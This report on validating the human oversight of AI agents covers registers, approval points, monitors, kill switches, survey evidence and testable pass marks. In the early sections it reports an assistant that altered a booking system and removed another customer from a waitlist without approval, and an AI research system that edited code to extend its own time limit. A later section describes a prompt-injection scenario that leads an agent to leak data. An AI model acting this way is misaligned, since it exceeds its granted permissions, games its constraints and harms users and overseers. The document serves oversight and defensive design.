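# Validating the oversight of AI agents deployed within organisations

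## What an oversight framework for AI agents is and what validating one means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools as well as producing text. Companies and public bodies use agents to handle customer requests, change software, approve purchases and pay out money. An oversight framework is the set of rules, people and tools an organisation uses to limit its agents, monitor them, stop them and answer for what they do. This organisation is called the deployer, to distinguish it from the company that built the agent's underlying model. Validating a framework means finding out whether it achieves its purpose in real use, which a deployer may not know even years after putting the framework in writing.

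### Why overseeing actions differs from checking answers

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for deployers from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that agents have no single agreed definition and describes them by their common features: they plan with some independence and act over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. Most current agents are built around a language model, which breaks the goal into steps and calls tools to carry them out. A tool may be anything from a web search to a connection that writes to a customer database or sends a payment.

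A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only once somebody believes it or acts on it, but an agent may act without a person in between. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, August 2026) described an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved either step, and the assistant could not put the other customer back on the list.

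Checking the final result would not have been enough there, since the user got the booking. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) explains why this happens. People who use an agent hand over the judgment about how to do the task as well as the task itself, and things can go wrong between the goal and the plan, or between the plan and its execution. One of the paper's examples is The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who looked only at the finished experiment could easily have missed that.

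How much oversight an agent needs depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which IMDA treats separately. The action-space is what the agent can do, such as whether it can change a database or only read it, and whether it can reach external systems or only internal ones. Autonomy is its freedom to decide when and how to act. An agent that follows a detailed procedure but has access to the payment system has little autonomy and a dangerous action-space, while one that plans freely inside a sealed test environment has a lot of autonomy and a safe action-space. IMDA also considers whether an action is reversible, since a wrongly scheduled meeting is easy to move but an email to a customer can't be unsent.

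### The parts of a framework

Government guides recommend mostly the same parts but group them differently. The most detailed on security is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

A framework needs a register that records which agents are running, what each is for, and who is responsible for it. The six agencies advise deployers to compare the register periodically with the agents actually running, and to refuse access to any agent that is not on it. Without that comparison, the register lists only the agents that people have reported. The rest of the framework does not cover unregistered agents, because the people responsible for oversight do not know they are running.

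Limits set what each agent may access and do. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. To illustrate the alternative, the agencies describe a company that wants to reduce friction and gives its procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

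An approval point is a step where the agent must wait for a person's consent. IMDA suggests placing approval points before high-stakes decisions, before irreversible acts such as payments and permanent deletions, and when the agent behaves unusually. Users can add their own, for instance for purchases above a certain amount. IMDA also advises keeping each approval request short, because a reviewer cannot judge pages of raw log.

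Between approval points, the deployer relies on monitors, software that watches an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. A simple monitor reacts to predefined events, such as repeated failed attempts to use a tool. Others look for unusual sequences of steps, and some are themselves AI agents.

When a monitor or a person finds something wrong, staff must be able to halt the agent and repair the damage. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in its *Agentic AI addendum* for government bodies, asks for kill switches and rollback. The six cyber agencies use "rollback" to mean returning the agent's software to an earlier version that behaved well, which does not reverse what the agent has already done, such as removing a customer from a waiting list. The distinction matters for testing, so from here on "rollback" means undoing the agent's actions, for example by recovering a payment or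 restoring a record.

Logs record what the agent did, with which tool and on whose authority. The agencies recommend running agents where they cannot write to their own logs. Even an unaltered log can be misleading. In the procurement example, the entries looked legitimate because the attacker used a trusted agent's identity.

The last part is people. IMDA divides the work among leaders who decide what agents may be used for, product teams who build and test them, security teams, and the staff who use them. The deployer remains responsible even when it buys the agent from someone else. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, justifies this on the grounds that the deployer knows the contracts, approval chains and local rules that make a particular action acceptable, and bears the consequences. (Wang also has a control scheme to promote, but this point does not depend on it.) The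 people a policy names as responsible for preventing harm also need the power to prevent it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that responsibility without this power creates an illusion of control.

### In the loop and on the loop

Human-in-the-loop means a person approves each action before the agent takes it. Human-on-the-loop means the agent runs by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. The Digital Transformation Agency requires Australian government bodies to use one or the other.

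One agent can be under both arrangements at once. Suppose a retailer's agent handles 2,000 refunds a day, averaging $50 each. It pays 1,800 automatically and holds the other 200 for a person to approve or reject. The retailer's rules select those 200 because they are unusual (a missing receipt, or a customer's third claim in a month), not because they are large, and they also average $50. A human in the loop therefore reviews $10,000 of refunds a day, while the agent pays $90,000 without waiting for approval. If the retailer tells its board that the agent has a human in the loop, that is true of only a tenth of the refunds.

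The retailer could hold all 2,000, but it would lose most of the benefit it bought the agent for. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. So in practice, the retailer has to decide which actions to hold and how to supervise the rest.

We can't tell from either label whether the supervision works. Passi and Singh call human-in-the-loop a shallow picture of oversight because it implies that placing a person in the process is enough. They set four conditions instead: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control, and timely intervention. A stop button provides only part of the control. For the 1,800 automatic refunds, the supervisor would need to know what a bad run of refunds looks like, see payments as they go out, have the authority to stop them, and be able to do so before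 much money has left.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or halts individual outputs. In systemic oversight, someone studies results in bulk and redesigns the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. At the retailer, the reviewer of the 200 does real-time oversight. A manager who reviews a month of refunds and rewrites the rules for holding them does systemic oversight, and may prevent more losses than the reviewer does.

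Any of these people can become less careful as the agent proves reliable. This tendency to over-trust an automated system is called automation bias, and because of it IMDA tells deployers to audit regularly whether human oversight still works. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May 2026 revision of the framework added case studies from organisations, including some on this problem.

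### Verification, validation and the auditor's two questions

An audit of that kind can check whether people follow the framework or whether the framework works. Engineers call the first verification and the second validation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary reproduces the definitions from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for quality management. It defines *verification* as confirmation, "through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". *Validation* is confirmation, also through objective evidence, that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been ...".

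Suppose the retailer's policy is to hold a customer's third refund claim within a month. Verification checks that the software holds such claims and that a reviewer sees them. Validation checks whether holding them keeps the retailer from paying refunds it does not owe. The rule could pass verification and still fail validation, for instance if dishonest customers open new accounts or if reviewers approve whatever reaches them.

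The same NIST glossary lists another sense of validation, from systems engineering, that amounts to checking a system against its specified requirements, which ISO calls verification. A vendor that says its controls are "validated" could therefore mean either validation or verification in ISO's terms.

Auditors draw a related distinction between a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness, and they have had longer to work out what counts as evidence of each. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, defines both terms. A control has design effectiveness if it would meet the company's objectives and prevent or detect errors and fraud that matter, provided that people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if it is operating as designed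 and the person operating it has that authority and competence. These definitions carry over easily to controls on an AI agent that pays refunds.

The PCAOB also ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily yield. From least to most, they are asking staff about the control, watching staff carry it out, inspecting the documents it leaves behind, and re-performing it, which means the auditor does the check again and compares results. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. The same limit applies to surveys in which managers report on their own frameworks without any inspection.

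Testing over a longer period also gives more evidence, which is why outside auditors write two types of report on service providers. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *DOD Service Organization Reports*, a type 1 examination assesses the design of controls on a specific date, while a type 2 examination also assesses whether they operated effectively over a specified period. A deployer that relies on an outside provider should ask which type it has been shown.

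A clean record is also weak evidence that controls work. A retailer that knows of no wrong refunds this year may have good controls, or it may have no way of noticing them when they happen. Under AS 2201, the severity of a weakness depends on whether the controls could reasonably fail and how large the resulting error might be, not on whether an error has already occurred.

### Five levels of evidence

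These ideas combine into five levels of evidence about a framework. The ordering is this report's own and doesn't come from any standard. The middle levels are based on the auditors' ideas, and the top level is based on the work of Gaube and colleagues, who measure the effectiveness of human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

| Level of evidence | What it would look like for the refund agent |
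|---|---|
| Exists on paper | A policy lists the agent, its limits, the rules for holding claims and the manager who answers for it |
| Soundly designed | An assessor follows a claim from request to payment and finds a suitable control for each kind of wrong refund the retailer fears |
| Operated as written | Three months of logs show that the unusual claims did wait and that an authorised reviewer decided each one; an auditor repeats a sample of the reviews and reaches the same decisions |
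| Works when a real or staged failure occurs | Testers place known wrong claims among the real ones and count how many the reviewers notice; staff halt the agent at night, time the stop and try to recover the money |
| Reduces harm compared with doing without | The retailer compares its losses, and its mistaken refusals, with and without the oversight |

Verification mostly involves showing that the framework exists and that people operate it as written. Judging the design addresses the framework's purpose, but the assessor relies on documents, interviews and observation of the process, and doesn't see the controls face a failure. Validation in the strict sense begins when the assessor can see how the controls perform in a real or staged failure.

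Showing that oversight operated as written falls well short of showing that it works when a failure occurs. Suppose that one in every hundred held claims is wrong. An auditor who repeats the review of 25 claims picked at random has a 78% chance of drawing no wrong claims. All 25 decisions would then agree, even if the original reviewers approved everything they were sent. To test whether reviewers catch wrong claims, someone has to make sure that they receive some.

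The levels do not always build on one another. A small firm with hardly any paperwork might stop its agent within a minute in a drill, while a large one with complete logs might take an hour. A good result also applies only to the part tested. A stop drill does not test the reviewers, and neither the drill nor a test of the reviewers covers an agent that is missing from the register.

Evidence that oversight reduces harm is the hardest kind to get, and the other kinds do not guarantee that harm falls. Gaube and colleagues point out that human overseers can introduce errors and biases. A reviewer who stops ten wrong refunds but refuses thirty honest customers may leave the retailer worse off. To test for this, the retailer could pay a random half of the 200 daily claims without review for four weeks, then have a separate team check all 5,600. If one claim in a hundred is wrong, each half would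 contain about 28 wrong claims, worth some $1,400. That is enough to distinguish reviewers who stop most wrong claims from reviewers who stop none, but not to make much finer distinctions. The retailer can afford this experiment, but a deployer whose agent could delete medical records cannot responsibly switch off oversight for half of them, so staged failures are likely to be the best evidence available to it.

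## How many organisations have formal oversight, and how many have tested it

Nearly all large US companies say they have an AI policy, but fewer than half say they have adapted their governance to agents. In broader surveys, 12% of respondents say their organisation regularly tests a way of shutting down its AI systems, and 20% say it has tested a plan for responding to AI failures. Nearly all of these figures come from managers and professionals describing their own organisations, and most of the surveys' sponsors sell advice, audits or training on AI governance.

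### The main surveys

EY, which sells auditing and consulting, ran two of the surveys. The first covered large US companies, and EY (2026) published it in September. Neely (2026), a Sydney consultant, listed its main figures in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*. EY ran the second with the research firm Oxford Economics, included government bodies, and released it on 3 December (EY, 2026). EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) gives the second survey's sample and detailed results.

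Three more surveys come from firms that advise companies on AI: Deloitte (2026), McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) and Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026). The final survey comes from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists that sells AI courses and credentials. ISACA (2026) announced the poll's main results, and a separate ISACA article gives the figure on testing.

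The quoted words in the table come from published accounts of the findings, and the questionnaires may have used different ones.

| Survey | Who answered | Finding as published | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, US poll, published September 2026 | 202 senior AI decision-makers at large US listed companies | "have a formal AI governance policy in place" | 98% |
| ISACA, 2026 | More than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and emerging technology | "have a formal, comprehensive AI policy" | 38% |
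| McKinsey, December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500 organisations, through people with responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment | "maturity levels of three or higher", out of four, in governing agents | About a third |
| Deloitte, report dated January 2026 | 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in AI programmes | "have a mature governance model in place for agentic AI" | 21% |
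| Grant Thornton, February to March 2026 | 950 senior US business leaders in ten industries | "have a tested AI incident response plan" | 20% |
| ISACA, 2026 | The same poll as above | "a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems" that is "tested regularly" | 12% |
| EY and Oxford Economics, published December 2026 | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | "monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities across most or all agents" | 6% |

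The figures range from 98% to 6% partly because the sponsors surveyed different people, but much of the spread comes from differences in the questions. This is easiest to see by comparing the same respondents' answers to two questions in one survey.

### From an AI policy to rules for agents

In EY's US poll, 98% of companies had an AI policy and 91% used agents, a figure that, according to Neely, includes pilots. EconoTimes reports that 49% of the companies using agents said they had not tailored their governance framework to agents. That is about 90 of roughly 184 companies, so at most 94, or 46% of the whole sample, had both agents and a framework tailored to them.

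The distinction matters because a general AI policy may have little to do with agents. A retailer's policy might forbid staff to paste customer data into a chatbot and require a lawyer to approve new AI suppliers. The retailer would count towards the 98% even if the policy set no limit on what its refund agent may pay and named nobody who can stop the agent.

Some of the gap between ISACA's 38% and EY's 98% arises because ISACA's figure counts only "comprehensive" policies. Another 30% of ISACA's respondents reported a limited policy, so 68% had a policy of some kind, while 25% had none. Company size probably explains much of the remaining gap. EconoTimes describes EY's sample as companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue (Neely describes them as valued at more than $1 billion), and companies of that size usually have compliance departments to write policies.

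The two sponsors also count differently. EY's results describe companies, whereas ISACA polled individual professionals and reported their answers as shares of organisations. If forty people at one bank answered, the bank could carry forty times the weight of a firm with one respondent. ISACA's figures are more useful for following a trend, provided it recruits in a similar way each year. The share with a comprehensive policy rose by ten points in a year, from 28% in 2025.

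### What counts as mature governance

In Deloitte's survey, 21% of respondents said their organisation had a mature governance model for AI agents. Deloitte's examples of mature governance include clear limits on the decisions an agent can make alone, real-time monitoring that flags unusual behaviour, and audit trails that record the full chain of an agent's actions.

A company with strict limits and good logs but no real-time monitoring might well not call its governance mature, which would put it in that 80% alongside companies with no controls at all. Some of the 80% may also have few or no agents, and a company with no agents isn't neglecting oversight by lacking a mature model for it. Deloitte found that 74% of respondents expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027, so about a quarter did not.

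McKinsey's figure looks similar but was calculated differently. McKinsey scored each organisation's answers against its own four-level maturity model, which runs from basic practices to a comprehensive and proactive programme. The model covers strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance and, for the first time in 2026, the governance of agents. Scoring answers this way makes it harder for respondents to claim maturity by defining it generously. But the result depends on where McKinsey set the boundary between levels 2 and 3, and the scores are still based on what respondents reported.

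McKinsey gives the share at level 3 or above as "about 30 percent" in one place and "about one-third" in another. With 500 organisations, the margin of error is about four points either way, so the difference hardly matters. Organisations with a clearly accountable owner for responsible AI scored 2.6 on average, against 1.8 for those without one. Appointing an owner may improve governance, but most people also consider accountability part of good governance. If accountability counts towards the score, some of the gap comes from how the score is calculated.

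### Why full coverage is so rare

EY's December figure is the lowest in the table partly because it counts only organisations that can monitor agents, detect problems and recover from them, and can do all this for most or all of their agents. EY calls this combination an "agentic chain of control".

Combining requirements like these lowers a percentage quickly. Suppose that 40% of organisations had each of the three capabilities across most of their agents, and that having one made an organisation no more or less likely to have another. Only 6.4% would then have all three. In practice, an organisation that is good at monitoring is probably better than average at detection too, so the calculation only illustrates the effect. In the survey, 52% of respondents said they used real-time oversight for most or all agents and 6% had the full set, so the 6% doesn't mean that the other 94% leave their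 agents unsupervised.

Counting agents equally also hides which ones matter. An organisation that closely supervised the agent that pays its suppliers but ignored ten agents that summarise meetings would not count towards the 6%, but it would if it covered those ten and ignored the payment agent. This matters in this sample because 41% of respondents let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them initiate financial transactions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. It would be more useful to know how many organisations have all three capabilities for every agent that can do any of these things.

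It is also doubtful whether respondents know what share of their agents their controls cover. Neely reports that 26% of companies in EY's US poll said they could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. Managers at those companies cannot say whether the controls cover most of their agents, even if they cover most of the agents on the register.

### How many have tested anything

ISACA's question about testing is the strictest in the table. The 12% counts only organisations with a documented shutdown or override process that staff test regularly. But 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process, so they could not have answered yes. Excluding them, about 20% of respondents (12 of every 61) reported a regularly tested process. The true figure for organisations could be higher or lower, depending on how many of the 39% work for one that has such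 a process.

Grant Thornton also found 20%, but for a looser requirement. It describes these organisations' response plans as "tested" in one passage and "practiced" in another. A company could reasonably say it had practised its plan after spending one afternoon talking through a hypothetical AI failure, which is much less demanding than regularly switching off a live system.

Grant Thornton also reports that nearly three in four organisations were piloting, scaling or running agentic AI. If the 20% with a tested plan is a share of all 950 respondents, it is about 190 organisations. Even if all of these used agents, they would make up about 27% of agent users, so at least seven in ten agent users would be giving agents access to their data and processes without a tested plan.

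ISACA and Grant Thornton both asked about AI systems or AI failures in general, so a company that had rehearsed the loss of its customer chatbot would count. Their figures also cover only the response to a failure that somebody has already noticed. There is a large gap, too, between what organisations think they could do and what they have tried. In EY's December survey, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, more than five times ISACA's share with a regularly tested shutdown process. (The samples differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide.)

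Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research and consulting firm, surveyed organisations about another part of the framework, the limits on what agents can access. TechInformed reports that the survey covered 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and that EMA ran it for Cequence Security, which sells security for agents. Compare the Cloud's *Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Are Scoped Correctly*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that two-thirds of organisations had not checked their agents' permissions. That would leave about a third that had, more than the share with a tested response plan. This is plausible, since comparing an agent's permissions with its task takes less organising than staging a failure.

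Grant Thornton's best-known figure is that 78% of leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. The 78% appears to include everyone who stopped short of "very confident", so it could include leaders who thought their company would probably pass. Nobody audited these companies, and Grant Thornton (2026) states in its press release that it uses "audit" only in a conceptual sense and that the answers reflect respondents' perceptions.

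Among organisations that had fully integrated AI, 74% were very confident of passing a governance audit, compared with 7% of those still piloting it. Grant Thornton is less careful with this result in its recommendations, where it says the first group is "10 times more likely to pass an independent governance audit". The survey measured only how confident they were. Organisations that have invested heavily in AI may have better governance, or they may just be more optimistic about it.

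### How much respondents know

All of these answers depend on the respondent knowing what controls the organisation has and what they do. EY (2025), a survey published a year earlier, gives some reason to doubt that respondents know this. It asked 975 executives with some responsibility for AI, at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, to identify the appropriate controls for five AI-related risks. On average, only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers, whose job includes these risks, did slightly worse, at 11%.

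The 12% appears to be an average across the five risks, which is different from saying that 12% of executives got all five right. It is also hard to interpret without the answer options. If each question had offered four controls, only one of them correct, people guessing at random would have scored 25%. A score of 12% therefore suggests a harder format, such as selecting every suitable control from a list. With five controls on the list there are 31 possible selections, and a guesser would pick the right one about 3% of the time. Specialists might also dispute EY's view of which controls are appropriate. (EY's release is not tidy on other details either, as it dates the fieldwork to August and September in one place and to July and August in another.)

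The same executives reported that their organisations had, on average, implemented seven of ten responsible AI measures. If most of them couldn't match a control to the risk it is meant to reduce, their reports that the controls are in place deserve less weight.

Executives at the same level can also disagree widely. In Grant Thornton's survey, 39% of chief information and technology officers said their workforce was fully ready to adopt AI, compared with 7% of chief operating officers and 12% overall. Surveying only technology chiefs would therefore have more than tripled the reported figure. The operating chiefs were also more worried about agents, with 54% concerned about regulatory and compliance uncertainty, against 20% of the technology chiefs. Technology chiefs know more about what software is running, while operating chiefs are closer to the work it affects, so neither group is obviously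 better placed to judge whether oversight works.

EY and Grant Thornton use "autonomous AI" for different technologies, so their adoption figures are not comparable. In March, EY (2026) published a poll under a headline about surging adoption of "autonomous AI", which it defined as AI that can perform any intellectual task at or above human capability. The agents companies use for tasks such as refunds do not meet that definition, so many respondents presumably had less capable systems in mind. Grant Thornton's press release uses the term for agents that its report describes as having access to company data and processes.

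The sponsors' interests probably influence the results too, though not in a simple way. A firm that sells governance advice benefits when governance looks weak, and it can create that impression with real data, by choosing a demanding threshold or putting the worst number in the headline. But EY also published the 98% figure for policies, which makes companies look well prepared, and McKinsey, which has much the same commercial interest, reported by far the lowest rate of AI incidents.

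### Why one survey finds 8% with incidents and another 99%

McKinsey found that about 8% of organisations reported AI-related incidents. In EY's December survey, 99% reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the previous 12 months that required intervention or remediation. These figures can both be true because EY's category is far wider, including near misses, and EY did not assess how serious the problems were.

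At 2,000 refunds a day, the retailer's agent handles 730,000 a year. If it decided 99.999% of them correctly, it would get about seven wrong. If a reviewer rejected one of those seven before any money left, the retailer would have had a near miss that required intervention and would belong in EY's 99%. It would probably not report an AI incident to McKinsey, because companies often use "incident" only for events serious enough to record and investigate.

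Under EY's definition, almost any organisation that runs agents at scale and monitors them will answer yes. The 99% figure is evidence that agents make mistakes and that organisations notice some of them, but it gives almost no information about harm. The 1% who reported no problem may have had very few agents or may not have been looking for problems.

Other surveys fall between McKinsey's 8% and EY's 99%, and most of the differences come from the definitions used. In the EMA survey for Cequence, TechInformed reports, 65% of respondents said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access: 29% reported a measurable impact on the organisation, and 36% caught the problem before it had a material effect. Compare the Cloud describes the 29% as a share of the 65%, which would reduce it to 19% of all respondents, but 29 and 36 add up to 65, so TechInformed's version is correct.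 In EY's US poll, by Neely's account, 36% of the companies using or piloting agents had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. So when researchers ask about real damage from agents, roughly a third of large organisations report it.

Enterprise DNA (2026) reports a much higher figure. In a survey of 804 senior decision-makers by Economist Enterprise, supported by the data security company Rubrik, 98% had experienced a "disruptive" agent-related incident. The organisations all had annual revenue of at least $500 million and, according to a press release carried by AAP, all operated agents in live use. Those facts would raise the figure, but they do not easily explain why it is about three times the share that reported real damage in the other two surveys. Either the respondents counted very mild problems as disruptive or the questionnaire encouraged them to say yes.

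EY's 2025 survey had a similar result for financial losses, with 99% of organisations reporting losses from AI-related risks and 64% putting them above $1 million. McKinsey's respondents answered only a few months later. The breadth of EY's categories explains some of the difference between the two surveys. Its most common risks included non-compliance with AI regulations and damage to sustainability goals, and few companies would log a missed sustainability target as an AI incident.

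McKinsey's 8% could also be too low because organisations can only report the incidents they detect. A company that improves its monitoring may well report more incidents the following year.

### Whether full controls stop more wrong actions

In its December survey, EY asked organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action whether they had prevented every such action from taking effect. EconoTimes reports that 77% of those with the full set of controls said yes, compared with 62% of those without it.

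The first group is small. Six per cent of 1,754 is about 105 organisations, and the comparison leaves out any of them that had not seen an incorrect action. Taking 105 as the upper limit, and the other 1,649 organisations as the second group, the usual margin of error for the gap is

1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 / 105 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 1,649) ≈ 0.084

The gap is therefore 15 points, give or take about 8, assuming both groups are random samples. If only 60 of the 105 had seen an incorrect action, the margin of error would grow to about 11 points. The two groups probably do differ.

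The cause of the difference is much harder to establish. Organisations with full controls may also have larger budgets, more experienced staff or simpler agents, and any of these could prevent errors from taking effect. EconoTimes likewise points out that the survey's association between controls and savings does not show that the controls caused the savings.

The word "every" creates a further difficulty, because the result depends on how many wrong actions an organisation's agents attempted. Suppose two organisations each have controls that stop 90% of wrong actions. If the first organisation's agent attempts two wrong actions in a year, there is an 81% chance that the controls stop both. The chance of stopping them all falls to 35% if the second organisation's agent attempts ten. The survey would most likely record the first organisation as a success and the second as a failure, even though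 their controls are equally good.

Organisations with full controls may face more wrong actions, since they reported giving their agents more freedom. In that group, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others, and 46% were willing to do so for regulatory filings, compared with 24%. If their agents take on more tasks that can go wrong, the comparison understates how well the controls work. But organisations that trust their controls this much may also be more inclined to believe that the controls stopped every wrong action.

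Weak monitoring can also make an organisation look better than it is. An organisation learns of a wrong action when a control blocks it, but may never find out about one that gets through. An organisation with poor monitoring could therefore truthfully say that it had stopped every wrong action it knew of, which may partly explain why 62% of those without full controls said so. If so, the true gap could be wider than 15 points.

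Among the organisations with full controls, 23% still reported that at least one wrong action took effect.

EY headlined its release with the claim that organisations with connected controls were more likely to report greater savings and to reinvest in growth. The association with savings is fairly solid. In the full-control group, 64% named time or cost savings on tasks as a leading benefit, against 39% of the rest. The association with reinvestment is weaker, with 60% of the full-control group putting their efficiency gains into new products, services or business models, compared with 50% of the others. Because the smaller group had at most 105 organisations, that 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points.

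### Company disclosures and engineers' accounts

A national statistics office could improve on these samples by drawing businesses at random from an official register. But managers would still fill in the form, so the answers would still be limited by what they know. Another approach is to look at what companies have disclosed publicly.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) analyses disclosures by 2,972 companies, which the foundation collects through its AI Company Data Initiative. Of these companies, 40% reported that their board or one of its committees oversees AI, but only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. About 13% said they aligned their AI strategy with a formal governance framework, though this group may overlap with the other two.

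The 12.4% and EY's 98% can both be true, because EY asked large US companies about any formal AI policy, while the 12.4% covers only published policies on human oversight, across 11 sectors and several regions. Some companies may have such a policy without publishing it, so the share with a policy could be higher than 12.4%. The share that practise human oversight could still be lower, because a company may not follow the policy it publishes.

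The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO data also depend partly on what companies choose to report. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* notes that the dataset combines public disclosures with companies' own survey responses. The Foundation and UNESCO found that companies refer to policies, committees and high-level oversight more often than they give evidence of operational controls, escalation procedures or monitoring. This still matches the overall pattern in the surveys of executives, in which organisations also have more governance on paper than they can show in operation.

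Engineers can describe how a particular system works, which chief executives usually can't. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results use only the 86 survey responses about agents in production or in pilots. In 68% of these systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% depend mainly on human evaluation. The interviewed teams often launched an agent inside the company first, where mistakes did less harm and staff were available to supervise.

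These results suggest closer supervision than the executives' answers do. One reason may be that the engineers described a single agent they had built, while the executives answered for every agent in the organisation. The sample may also favour careful teams. Pan and colleagues recruited through events at the University of California, Berkeley, online communities and their own professional networks, and set out to study successful deployments. They caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

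A limit of ten steps can also offer less protection than it appears to. The retailer's agent might look up an order, check the receipt, apply the refund policy and send the payment in only four steps, so the money would be gone before the limit required a person to step in. Effective oversight requires a person to intervene before the harmful action, which a step limit does not guarantee.

Three-quarters of the teams used no formal benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions of the agent in live use. Pan and colleagues found that benchmarks were scarce and hard to create for this kind of work. Human judgment is therefore the main check on most of these agents, but the share of teams that rely on it does not measure how often that judgment is right. Pan and colleagues are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems,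 which would replace the engineers' descriptions with observation.

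## Deciding what the framework must achieve before testing it

A retailer's policy might contain the sentence "refunds are subject to human oversight". No test could prove this false, because it would be true whether reviewers caught every wrong refund or approved whatever reached them, and even if only one refund a day went to a person. Before testing its oversight, the retailer needs to replace the sentence with a claim about what the oversight prevents, how often and under what conditions.

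### From a policy sentence to a testable claim

The retailer starts with its register, since any claim about its agents covers only the ones it knows about. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares an organisation's register of AI systems with what is running in its cloud account. In the one workspace scanned, the software found four active models. One, a custom classifier in live use, was missing from the register and had no named owner.

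The register entry for each agent in scope should give its version, tools and volume of work, because a test result applies only to the set-up that was tested. Suppose the refund agent can read orders and customer records, send payments and write to customers.

The next step is to list the harm these tools could do, alone and in combination. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to read a database and send email. If it reads confidential records and then emails an outsider, it may leak them, although neither step looks wrong by itself. In another of the paper's scenarios, a customer service agent opens a support ticket containing an attacker's hidden instructions and follows them by disclosing account data. The refund agent could do the same. It could also pay ten $50 refunds to one bank card under ten customer names,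 even though each refund is within the rules.

The retailer then names the control that should catch each harmful action. If it cannot name one, it has found a gap in the design without running a test. The last column below states each control as a claim that a test could disprove.

| Harmful action | Control meant to catch it | Testable claim |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong claim goes to a reviewer and the agent then pays it | Reviewer | Reviewers reject at least 80% of the wrong claims they receive |
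| An honest customer gets no refund | Second check of refusals | Reviewers refuse no more than 2% of valid claims |
| The agent pays a wrong claim automatically | Monitor on outgoing payments | The monitor flags at least 80% of wrong payments within an hour |
| The agent sends money to an account the customer did not pay from | Fixed limit in the payment software | The software blocks every attempt, by every route |
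| The agent follows hidden instructions and discloses another customer's data | Limit on which records it can open | The agent cannot open any record except the claimant's |
| The agent keeps paying after staff notice a fault | Stop control | Staff halt the agent within 15 minutes at any hour |

The limits on payments and records are fixed rules in software, so they should work every time, and repeating the same attempt fifty times would reveal little. It is more useful to try each way money could reach the wrong account, such as a partial refund, store credit converted into cash, or a refund just after a customer changes card details. Reviewers and monitors will always miss something, so the retailer has to decide how much they can be allowed to miss.

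### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark should follow from the loss the retailer can tolerate. If one in a hundred of the 200 held claims is wrong, as before, that is two a day, or $36,500 a year at $50 each. If management will accept losing $7,500 of this, reviewers must reject at least

1 − 7,500 / 36,500 ≈ 79.5%

of the wrong claims, which the retailer can round to 80%.

The 1,800 automatic refunds put more money at risk. If one in 200 is wrong, the agent makes nine wrong payments a day, worth $164,250 a year. To keep the loss below $50,000, the retailer must save about 70% of that money. Staff must still recover the payments that the monitor flags. If they can recover nine in ten of those flagged within an hour, the monitor has to flag about 77% of the wrong payments in that time, so 80% is again a convenient target.

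These figures depend on how common wrong refunds are, so a separate team should first check a random sample. If the team checks 1,000 automatic refunds and finds five wrong, the amount at risk could be anywhere from about $50,000 to $380,000 a year. At the low end, the retailer could stay within its limit almost without the monitor, but at the high end the monitor would have to flag about 96% of wrong payments. Because this range is so wide, it is worth checking more than 1,000 refunds before setting the mark.

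With these numbers, the retailer can replace its vague sentence:

> In any two weeks of normal trading, reviewers reject at least 80% of the wrong claims they receive and no more than 2% of the valid ones. A monitor flags at least 80% of wrong automatic refunds within an hour. Staff can halt the agent within 15 minutes at any hour.

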